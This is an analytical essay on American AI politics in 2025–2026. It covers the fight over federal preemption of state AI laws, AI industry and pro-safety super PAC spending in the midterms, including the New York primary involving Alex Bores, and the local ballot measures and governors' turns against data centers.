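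State officials responded with nearly the same letters as before. More than 290 state legislators signed one, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, and the National Association of Attorneys General announced another in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State* (2025). Public opinion can help officials argue their case even when voters give the issue low priority, and House Democrats also quoted the polls. A letter from Matsui (2025) and colleagues cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

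Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic votes, which gave opponents of preemption an advantage. In a letter, Senator Ed Markey asked his Democratic colleagues to commit to voting against the whole defense bill if it included preemption (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). On December 2, House majority leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for other places, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill without a vote, so Republicans did not have to take a public position on it again.

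### The executive order of December 2025

Nine days after Scalise spoke, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not needed for building networks. This condition closely resembles the one in Cruz's bill.

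The order did less than the moratorium would have done, because a president cannot cancel state laws. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). People who want less regulation also see the order as limited. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom argued that preempting state laws would take a bipartisan deal in Congress, even with all three branches of government involved. An act of Congress would have immediately stopped states from enforcing their laws. Under the order, the government has to sue and win, or make states afraid of losing money.

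Trump could do this much without Congress because the executive branch already decides whom to sue and has some discretion over grants. To reverse the order against his wishes, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Ninety-nine senators had voted against the moratorium, but most of the Republicans among them had been ready to accept it a day earlier and were unlikely to defy the president over a weaker version. Trump also cannot run for president again. In July, activists had asked him to stay silent, which he could do without giving anything up, but by December they would have had to make him abandon a position he had taken in public.

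The order seems to have worked mainly by discouraging states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because the legislature had already amended the law once.

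In Tennessee, Republican state senator Ken Yager had introduced a bill that prohibited AI developers from making misleading statements about major safety risks and required plans for protecting children. On April 7, 2026, he told the Senate that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House." The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that the amendment deleted parts of the bill to concentrate on child safety and reporting. The White House thus targeted the provisions on major safety risks, which few people were defending, and left alone child safety, the issue that had defeated the moratorium.

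In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling, and Congress had not passed preemption.

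### Stopping a law and passing one

By then, the proposals in Congress had become narrower. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had objected in a letter, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). In November, Trahan proposed rewriting the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats had just won the House, which must have helped her at least as much as the letter did.

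Organized groups have therefore protected state AI laws roughly as gun owners protect gun rights, but without needing millions of committed voters. Their allies included governors, attorneys general and a popular radio-style show, each of which could reach particular senators. But stopping a measure in Congress is far easier than passing one. In July 2025, opponents needed four Republican senators to stop the attempt to block state laws. A federal AI safety law would need a majority of the House, 60 senators and, in practice, the president's signature.

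The coalition would also be hard to keep together for that purpose. Its members agreed that Congress should not block state AI laws, but a Texas Republican who wants light regulation with protections for children and a Californian who wants safety testing for advanced models would write very different laws. Some of the conservatives have since moved toward AI safety. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have AI models vetted before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The prevailing view in the White House was still that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly, and even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

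The coalition also can do little about safety bills that die quietly in committee, because there is no deadline at which 3,000 callers could make a difference. After the July vote, the technology industry went beyond quiet lobbying. On August 26, 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs that would target politicians skeptical of AI.

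## AI campaign money in the 2026 elections

The industry announced two super PACs in August 2025. Leading the Future became the main force in races for Congress, while Meta's committee put money into state contests. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to help candidates who want AI rules. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. On both sides, most of the money with a known source came from a few investors, executives and companies, so there is little sign that public concern about AI turned into donations.

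### Who gave the money

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, who co-founded a Republican consultancy, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The network's two arms are Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

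The network raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Half of that came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had each given $25 million by the election. The two founders, their firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a total of $125 million, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

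In April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but in June its filings showed just over $75 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The higher figure may include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. A group that wants to frighten politicians also has a reason to announce the largest total it can.

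Public First's parent organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It wants AI companies to tell the authorities about advanced systems ahead of time, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and states to keep their power to regulate. Koltai reports that Anthropic has given it $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited spending this money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift can free up the group's other money for elections by paying for its other work.

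By June 30, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name. Its organizers attributed the late surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs, but the money could have come from thousands of worried citizens or from a few wealthy donors. Carson said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had donated.

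Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, raised $20.74 million by the end of September. Three Public First bodies supplied $19.45 million (94%), and everybody else gave about $1.3 million. The largest individual gift, $100,000, came from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, and another $50,000 came from someone at Meta's superintelligence lab. Small donors therefore gave at most a few percent directly, though more of them may have given through the nonprofit.

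Candidates' fundraising can also indicate public concern, because federal law limits how much each person can give a candidate. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran for Congress in Manhattan, was probably the best-known candidate in the country for AI rules. As of the spring, he had raised $2.87 million, according to White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. Two of his rivals had raised $2.07 million and $2.3 million, and a third, George Conway, had raised $3.23 million. If many Americans were giving money because of AI, Bores would probably have raised more relative to his rivals.

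Giving by AI companies is highly concentrated too. Citation Needed, the publication behind White's tracker, attributes $199 million in political contributions to 18 AI-related companies. Andreessen Horowitz accounts for 47% of this, OpenAI for 25% and Anthropic for 10%. The total includes contributions unrelated to AI.

Campaign money had some of the influence left open by voters' low interest in AI safety, and it came from both supporters and opponents of AI rules. By late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to a Transformer count reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In July, Citation Needed had Leading the Future slightly ahead of Public First, probably because the two trackers count different groups. Both counts showed the two sides close. In Culpepper's takeover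 cases, managers faced no opponent with comparable resources. Supporters of AI rules had such resources because Anthropic, a leading AI company, and some of the industry's employees agreed with them. That money would be at risk if Anthropic changed its position, regardless of how many voters wanted rules.

### Borrowing from crypto

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and Vlasto works for both. Fairshake raised a very large fund, used it against candidates who favored strict regulation, and rewarded friends in both parties. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. White reports that the ads focused on issues other than cryptocurrency, promising that Brown's opponent would bring back manufacturing jobs and stop illegal immigrants from taking Ohio's tax dollars.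 Congress then passed a law that the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar.

The crypto industry's method of campaign spending suits an issue that few voters care about. If most people have no opinion of an industry, it can spend money on any subject, and no large group of voters will hold its support against a candidate. But most people already have an opinion of AI, usually a bad one.

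Citation Needed's July figures show how each network divided its spending.

| Spending by July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.1 million |

Leading the Future had spent about $8 million opposing Bores, essentially all the money it had spent against any candidate. Two-thirds of its total spending went toward supporting candidates.

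### Advertisements that left out AI

In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, as a "MAGA warrior." In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA." Leading the Future funded both ads, and neither mentioned AI. Koltai found them in a study of more than 300 online video campaigns. Public First's two arms similarly backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, using ads with opposite messages about Trump and no mention of AI.

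Television ads often left out AI as well. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most ads by AI super PACs in Texas did not mention it. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions on the March primaries, but Fortune (2026) reported that their ads and fliers rarely referred to either industry.

These groups largely bought the same kinds of ads as everyone else. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that over 70% of pro-Republican broadcast ads in House and Senate races since January 2025 mentioned the president, so a group backing a Republican in a primary had an obvious message to copy.

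Super PACs run ads to win votes, and they can afford to test which messages work. Leading the Future had a clear reason not to mention AI, because its position is unpopular and an honest ad might have hurt its candidates. Public First did not have that reason. Large majorities of voters favor safety rules, and it could have told them that its candidates agreed. In the Texas ads it talked about Trump instead, which suggests that its strategists did not think a popular position on AI would win as many votes. Koltai's examples do not show how often Public First made that choice, though. AI might also win some votes but be left out of a thirty-second ad because another subject wins more.

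One American Mission ad for Gober did come close to the subject of AI, praising his support for investment in Texas technology to "defeat China." The ad used the popular half of the competitiveness argument and omitted the other half, that America should regulate AI less in order to win, which most voters reject in polls. Similarly, an ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation." Neither ad explained what the candidate would do about AI, though Steinmann's website listed cutting regulations to ensure dominance over China in AI.

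Voters also could not easily learn who had paid. Names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC do not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Even voters who knew which group was backing a candidate could not always tell the candidate's position on AI. Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer in Texas. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws, which Public First has fought to protect. Carson has said he would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, so the two positions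 are not completely incompatible. But a voter could hardly have guessed either position from the ads.

### The New York primary

The networks fought each other directly in one race, the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target. It supported the weakened law but still opposed him, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

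According to *The Influence Machine*, ads from the Leading the Future network instead accused Bores of "enabling ICE [the federal immigration agency] and powering their deportations" because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir. The network evidently believed that Manhattan Democrats would turn against Bores over immigration but not over AI rules.

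Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Stan. Estimates of the spending for him vary more. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First, Rogelberg reports $19 million from super PACs that favor AI safety, and Sledge's count of $21.3 million from the two networks together implies about $13 million for Bores. The higher totals may include other groups or later filings. By all three estimates, far more AI money was spent for Bores than against him. Much of that support came after White's spring count of $6.3 million against him and $3.5 million for him.

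Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, accused Carson and his allies of spin in an article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group for AI safeguards: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson replied that he was eager for another expensive fight. Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated, and he thought the group knew it had not caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds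 resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the vote, went further. It argued that the crypto industry's campaign strategy does not work for AI, and that Bores gained support after the attacks began. Bores lost, but that does not refute Piper's argument. He was a little-known assemblyman who came second in a field that included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and the attacks gave him publicity and a reason to ask for help. It is impossible to tell from one race whether he would have done better or worse if both networks had stayed away.

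Both leading candidates in the primary wanted AI rules, so the result was not a vote on whether to have them. Leading the Future spent $8 million, but the winner, who is likely to enter Congress, disagreed with it on much the same points as Bores did. The group's only gain, if any, was a warning to other politicians. Public First spent more but did not show that it could protect Bores, who had taken the political risk.

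### Win records

Most of the candidates each network backed won their primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, two were still waiting for their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, according to CNBC. Every candidate Public First Action backed had won except Bores.

These win records reflect the choice of candidates more than the effect of money. Fox News reported that in one round of spending, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom already had Trump's endorsement. Backing likely winners can greatly inflate a win rate. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92% for 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money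 had gone to candidates who lost.

The money may well have affected some primaries. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, who was running for an open seat that the Republican nominee was likely to win in November. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who finished primary night just over 1,000 votes ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She kept her place on the ballot, and in a race that close almost any large expense could have decided the result. Outside money probably has more effect in primaries than in general elections, because primaries have fewer voters and no party labels to guide them.

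The networks became much more cautious after June. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate political spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI. Leading the Future's money went mostly to safe seats, and caution may not be the only reason. Gaining the goodwill of a legislator who is sure to win costs little, and staying out of the fight for control of Congress avoids antagonizing either party.

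In the closest races in November, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Among them was a Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom Leading the Future spent the most on in the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

That claim goes too far. Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans lost close races almost everywhere. If voters had been punishing candidates for siding with the industry, Republicans supported by Public First should have done noticeably better than those supported by Leading the Future. Their losses suggest that party was the main explanation. The results do show that the money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, and this narrower conclusion still matters to a politician deciding how much to fear such spending.

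### Whether legislators fear being targeted

According to the deterrence theory, legislators avoid AI rules because they fear a super PAC spending millions against them more than they fear voters who want rules. Kovacevich told Rogelberg the strategy was partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them."

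Voters still matter in this theory, because a super PAC can only hurt a candidate by changing votes. AI's low priority among voters makes the threat stronger, because a legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill gains few votes and may lose many more to the super PAC's ads, which can be about crime or immigration instead of AI.

The consultants' advice to Democrats in close House races to avoid talking about AI regulation is some evidence that campaigns took the threat seriously. In December 2025, operatives in both parties also privately described Leading the Future as one of three outside forces that every campaign in a competitive primary had to reckon with, along with the cryptocurrency industry and pro-Israel groups, according to an article republished by The Greek Courier (2026). The article also quotes the view that AI was not yet a big enough issue to voters. Campaigns were comparing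 the two risks, as the theory supposes.

But the threat is small for most members of Congress. The attack on Bores cost $8 million, so even $125 million would pay for only about 15 such campaigns, and the House alone has 435 seats. Leading the Future would sensibly save its attacks for the people who write and lead AI bills, rather than spend money on a member who votes for a popular bill along with 217 others. If the theory is right, fear should reduce the number of legislators willing to champion strict rules more than it changes how the rest vote. That could still be enough to keep a bill from reaching a vote.

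The New York and Utah primaries suggest that some politicians were not deterred. Lasher promised to pursue AI rules even after watching the network spend millions against a rival over them. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure on AI safety, campaigned against money from AI super PACs, and won a race for the state senate. But both of these candidates ran and won. A legislator who quietly decided not to introduce a bill would not be visible, so the known cases make deterrence look weaker than it is.

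State officials' behavior is also hard to interpret. The industry's announcement of its super PACs did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53 five weeks later, but he could not run for governor again and the law was mild. Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act look more like deference to the industry, but they could equally have come from ordinary lobbying or a wish to match California as from fear of an advertising campaign.

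Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains the spending more simply, saying the groups try "to elect kindred spirits." Leading the Future's spending fits this explanation. By July, two-thirds of it had gone to supporting candidates and the rest to opposing a single person. Roberts also noted that newly elected members have little influence over which bills reach the floor. But a group can try to help allies and frighten opponents at the same time, and money it hasn't spent can frighten people without appearing in the spending figures.

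Public First tried to counter the threat by promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Bores had strong support and still lost. A cautious legislator could conclude that such support doesn't guarantee a win, or that being attacked brings in more money than it costs. The second conclusion seems closer to the truth, given the totals, but a politician may still not want to take the risk.

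The theory is weakest in assuming that voters won't know or care where the money comes from. Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, two Illinois Democrats, made an issue of the cryptocurrency industry's spending against them and won their primaries. White argues that such money can become a liability once candidates expose it. AI companies face a greater risk of this than crypto companies, because far more voters have a view of AI. An attack ad paid for by the AI industry lets the targeted candidate talk about AI, an issue on which most voters agree with the candidate. It also makes AI more salient in that race than the candidate could have afforded to do alone.

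By the autumn, some of the industry seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Fairshake had a more direct setback in November, when Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million in spending by the cryptocurrency industry to stop him. White thinks these groups influence Congress largely because lawmakers fear their dominance, and that they have now lost much of that dominance. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores, and its main donors could write a few checks to replace what it had spent.

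## Local votes on data centers

The super PACs mostly kept AI out of their advertisements, but in 2026 voters in dozens of American towns voted directly on data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local data center measures on the November 3 ballot, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. By the summer of 2026, governors who had courted data centers a year earlier were restricting them. This fits the low-salience argument, which predicts that officials will give way first on the AI issue that voters already act on.

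### Why data centers became salient

In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans for the first time about building an AI data center in their area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 7% were strongly in favor. Fewer people (53%) opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. In other 2026 polls, opposition ranged from 65%, in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, to 75%, in an August survey for the news site Heatmap.

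Strong support for a local data center fell from 13% to 4% in the year before Heatmap's poll, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. In the spring, Ballotpedia News' *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* listed only five local measures planned for 2026. By November 13, voters had decided 47, according to McCauley's (2026) *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

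Data centers easily meet Arnold's conditions for voters to turn against a legislator. Neighbors can see and hear the building. It needs large amounts of electricity and water, and households get bills for both. The town council, whose members live nearby, often has to rezone the land or approve a tax agreement.

Platt (2026) reports in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that a project in Clarksville, Arkansas, met opposition only after the developers began clearing trees. In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with a developer in July 2025. A local opponent told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Until then, this was quiet politics much as Culpepper describes it, but developers cannot keep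 a building site secret for long.

Residents could also act on data centers through local votes. In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to put each of the council's two financing decisions to a public vote. A residents' group in Port Washington, Wisconsin, forced a vote in April on whether the city should need voters' approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which cities use to support data centers. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that 66% voted yes and calls the measure the first of its kind. In Monterey Park, California, residents voted for a data center ban in June, three months after the developer withdrew, and nobody formally campaigned against the ban, according to the magazine Governing. ControlAI's supporters, by contrast, can write to officials about superintelligence, but no legislature has to put their demand to a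 vote.

### The ballot measures of 2026

Bonatesta's breakdown of the 41 measures separates restrictions from proposals that would have helped developers.

| Measure on November 3 | Number | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
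| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission or terms for particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals favorable to data centers. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, but if voters had simply been cautious, most of the restrictions would have failed too. Voters evidently understood whether they were voting for or against data centers. Of the 40 results against development, 31 have legal force and nine do not.

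Ohio had 21 of the 41 ballot measures on data centers. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw 20 megawatts of power or need half a million gallons of water daily. In Perry, developers of the largest data centers must offer the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks. Wilmington voters refused to rezone four residential parcels. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban into the city charter with about 77% of the vote, according to Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*.

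Published totals differ slightly. Rogelberg cites 45 measures, a count from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which adds information from county election offices and local news to Ballotpedia's list. Reason reported the day after the election that the side against data centers had lost two races. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, while Ballotpedia counts three, probably because it classifies a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. Ballotpedia's figures are the safest to use because it sorted the measures by type and state after the vote. The differences hardly affect the result.

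The one exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The proposal would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a project. It would not have affected the data center already being built there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the proposal also covered other businesses and would have been too expensive for such a small city. The vote is therefore weak evidence that residents like data centers.

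Clarksville became a second exception on December 1, when voters allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for the data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The approval took two measures, so the side against development had won 46 of the year's 49 measures by then. In both towns, developers had already started building. A no vote in Clarksville would not have directly stopped the project, and the town might have lost the payments the developer had agreed to make in place of taxes.

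The near-unanimous results also overstate how uniform opinion is across the country. Towns vote on data centers mostly when a developer wants to build one and enough people object, so the results rarely include places that welcome the industry. Mills reports that Mamo, the Democratic adviser, said some parts of the country want the economic development. Still, Gallup's survey found no demographic group in which a majority favored a local data center.

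### How governors changed their positions

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a law in 2015 that exempted large data centers from sales tax for up to 20 years. In November 2025, at an event for a $40 billion Google investment, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) traces what he said and did over the following year, as he ran for re-election.

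On June 10, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for sweeping regulation of data centers. Sentendrey and Ardary (2026) reported this as a change of position in *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. At a campaign stop on June 30, he said of the tax exemption he had signed, "We must eliminate the tax break they are getting." In August he stopped new large data centers from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. President Trump called this a mistake, but Abbott defended it, Jones (2026) reported in *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*.

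On September 21, Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the audits were complete. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he wrote in a letter quoted in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election.

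Her prediction was off by nine days. Abbott lost on November 3, and on November 13 his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, although the grid operator did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a SpaceX data center.

This timing closely resembles what Bouton and colleagues found among senators, who moved toward voters with intense views as an election approached. Abbott's change was much larger than theirs, and he reversed part of it after he lost the election and no longer needed votes. Perhaps he would have kept the pause if he had won, since he would have had to explain lifting it to people who had just voted for him. His office's explanation has some support, because 93% of the projects had answered the grid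 operator's questions. But his September letter had made permits conditional on finished audits, and he did not wait for the audits.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, was an early champion of data centers, including a $20 billion commitment from Amazon. On August 18, 2026, while running for re-election, he signed an order restricting them, which McGoldrick described as a hard line against an industry Shapiro had once courted (*In a major shift, Gov. Josh Shapiro restricts data center development*, 2026). He called the companies "recklessly" pushing data centers "greedy" and "predatory" (The Express, *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short*, 2026). Developers must pay their own energy costs, meet high environmental standards and get local approval (6abc, *Pa. Governor Shapiro sets new requirements for data center projects*, 2026). According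 to Aton and Marshall, the order effectively halts new projects that local officials oppose, though it is not a moratorium (*Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*, 2026).

In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on new data centers of the largest kind. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums. In Texas, the Republican chair of the state senate's finance committee is one of 23 senators backing a bill to repeal the tax exemption for data centers. Trump, who cannot run for president again, was the main exception to this opposition and attacked communities that blocked data centers.

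Hinojosa softened her tone at least a little after winning. During the campaign, she burned a copy of the tax law in a video and said that data centers were "guzzling up all our water." After the election, she told CNN that she did not hate data centers themselves, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas." She has not dropped her proposals and does not take office until January 19, so it is too early to call this a retreat.

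These governors acted against an industry with far more money than the residents who opposed it, and Abbott also defied a president of his own party. Fear of donors evidently did not stop them on an issue that voters were acting on. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, so it is harder to tell whether the changes won any votes.

The case also cannot isolate the effect of salience, because public opinion changed at the same time as officials' behavior. Abbott may have responded because more Texans disliked data centers or because more of them cared about the issue. The best evidence for the second explanation is that he lifted the pause only ten days after the election, though data centers had not become popular in that time.

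### Whether opponents are worried about AI

Some observers think data centers stand in for AI as a whole. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) argues that voters know data centers, economic inequality and billionaires' election spending are connected. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that people's concerns range from energy bills to anger at the power of technology companies. Buchanan, the Republican pollster, heard focus group participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." When he explained that data centers also support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

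The other view is that people object to what a data center would do to their town. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the election results to worries about energy bills, land use and local control. Gallup's evidence mostly supports this view. In April, it asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, 22% mentioned the quality of local life, and about one in five mentioned costs. Concerns about AI accounted for most of the remaining answers. In TrueDot's later poll, worries about utilities also far outweighed worries about AI harms.

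But electricity bills may matter less than Britschgi and others suppose. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the cost and supply of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who did not. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment (78% compared with 52%).

The ballot measures cannot show how much voters care about AI safety. They limit the land, power and water that data centers use, but a town has no practical way to make an AI company test its models. A Grove City resident who was afraid of superintelligence could do nothing about it on the ballot except vote against data centers.

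Gallup told respondents that the data center would support AI, while the University of Virginia did not give the data center's purpose, at least in its published summary. Opposition was only 6 points lower in the University of Virginia survey, which suggests that mentioning AI adds little opposition. But the surveys differed in other ways, and by 2026 many people probably associated data centers with AI already. A pollster could test the effect of mentioning AI by describing the same building to half of a sample as a center for AI and to the other half as a center for banking records.

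The present evidence suggests that most opponents are worried about water, noise, land and utility bills, and that a general dislike of AI companies makes it easier for them to say no. That dislike comes mostly from concerns other than safety, such as resentment of billionaires or fear of surveillance or layoffs. People who feel this way may well support AI safety rules when a pollster asks, but testing a model for dangerous abilities would not address their concerns.

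### Why safety rules are harder to fight for

The harm from a data center falls on the people who live near it, while the benefits of the AI it runs are spread across the world, so a few thousand people have a strong reason to organize. With AI safety rules, the companies have the stronger reason to organize, because the cost falls on a handful of them and the benefit is spread over everybody, mostly in the future. Voters also will not see the accidents that the rules prevent if they work, whereas residents who defeat a data center can see that it was not built.

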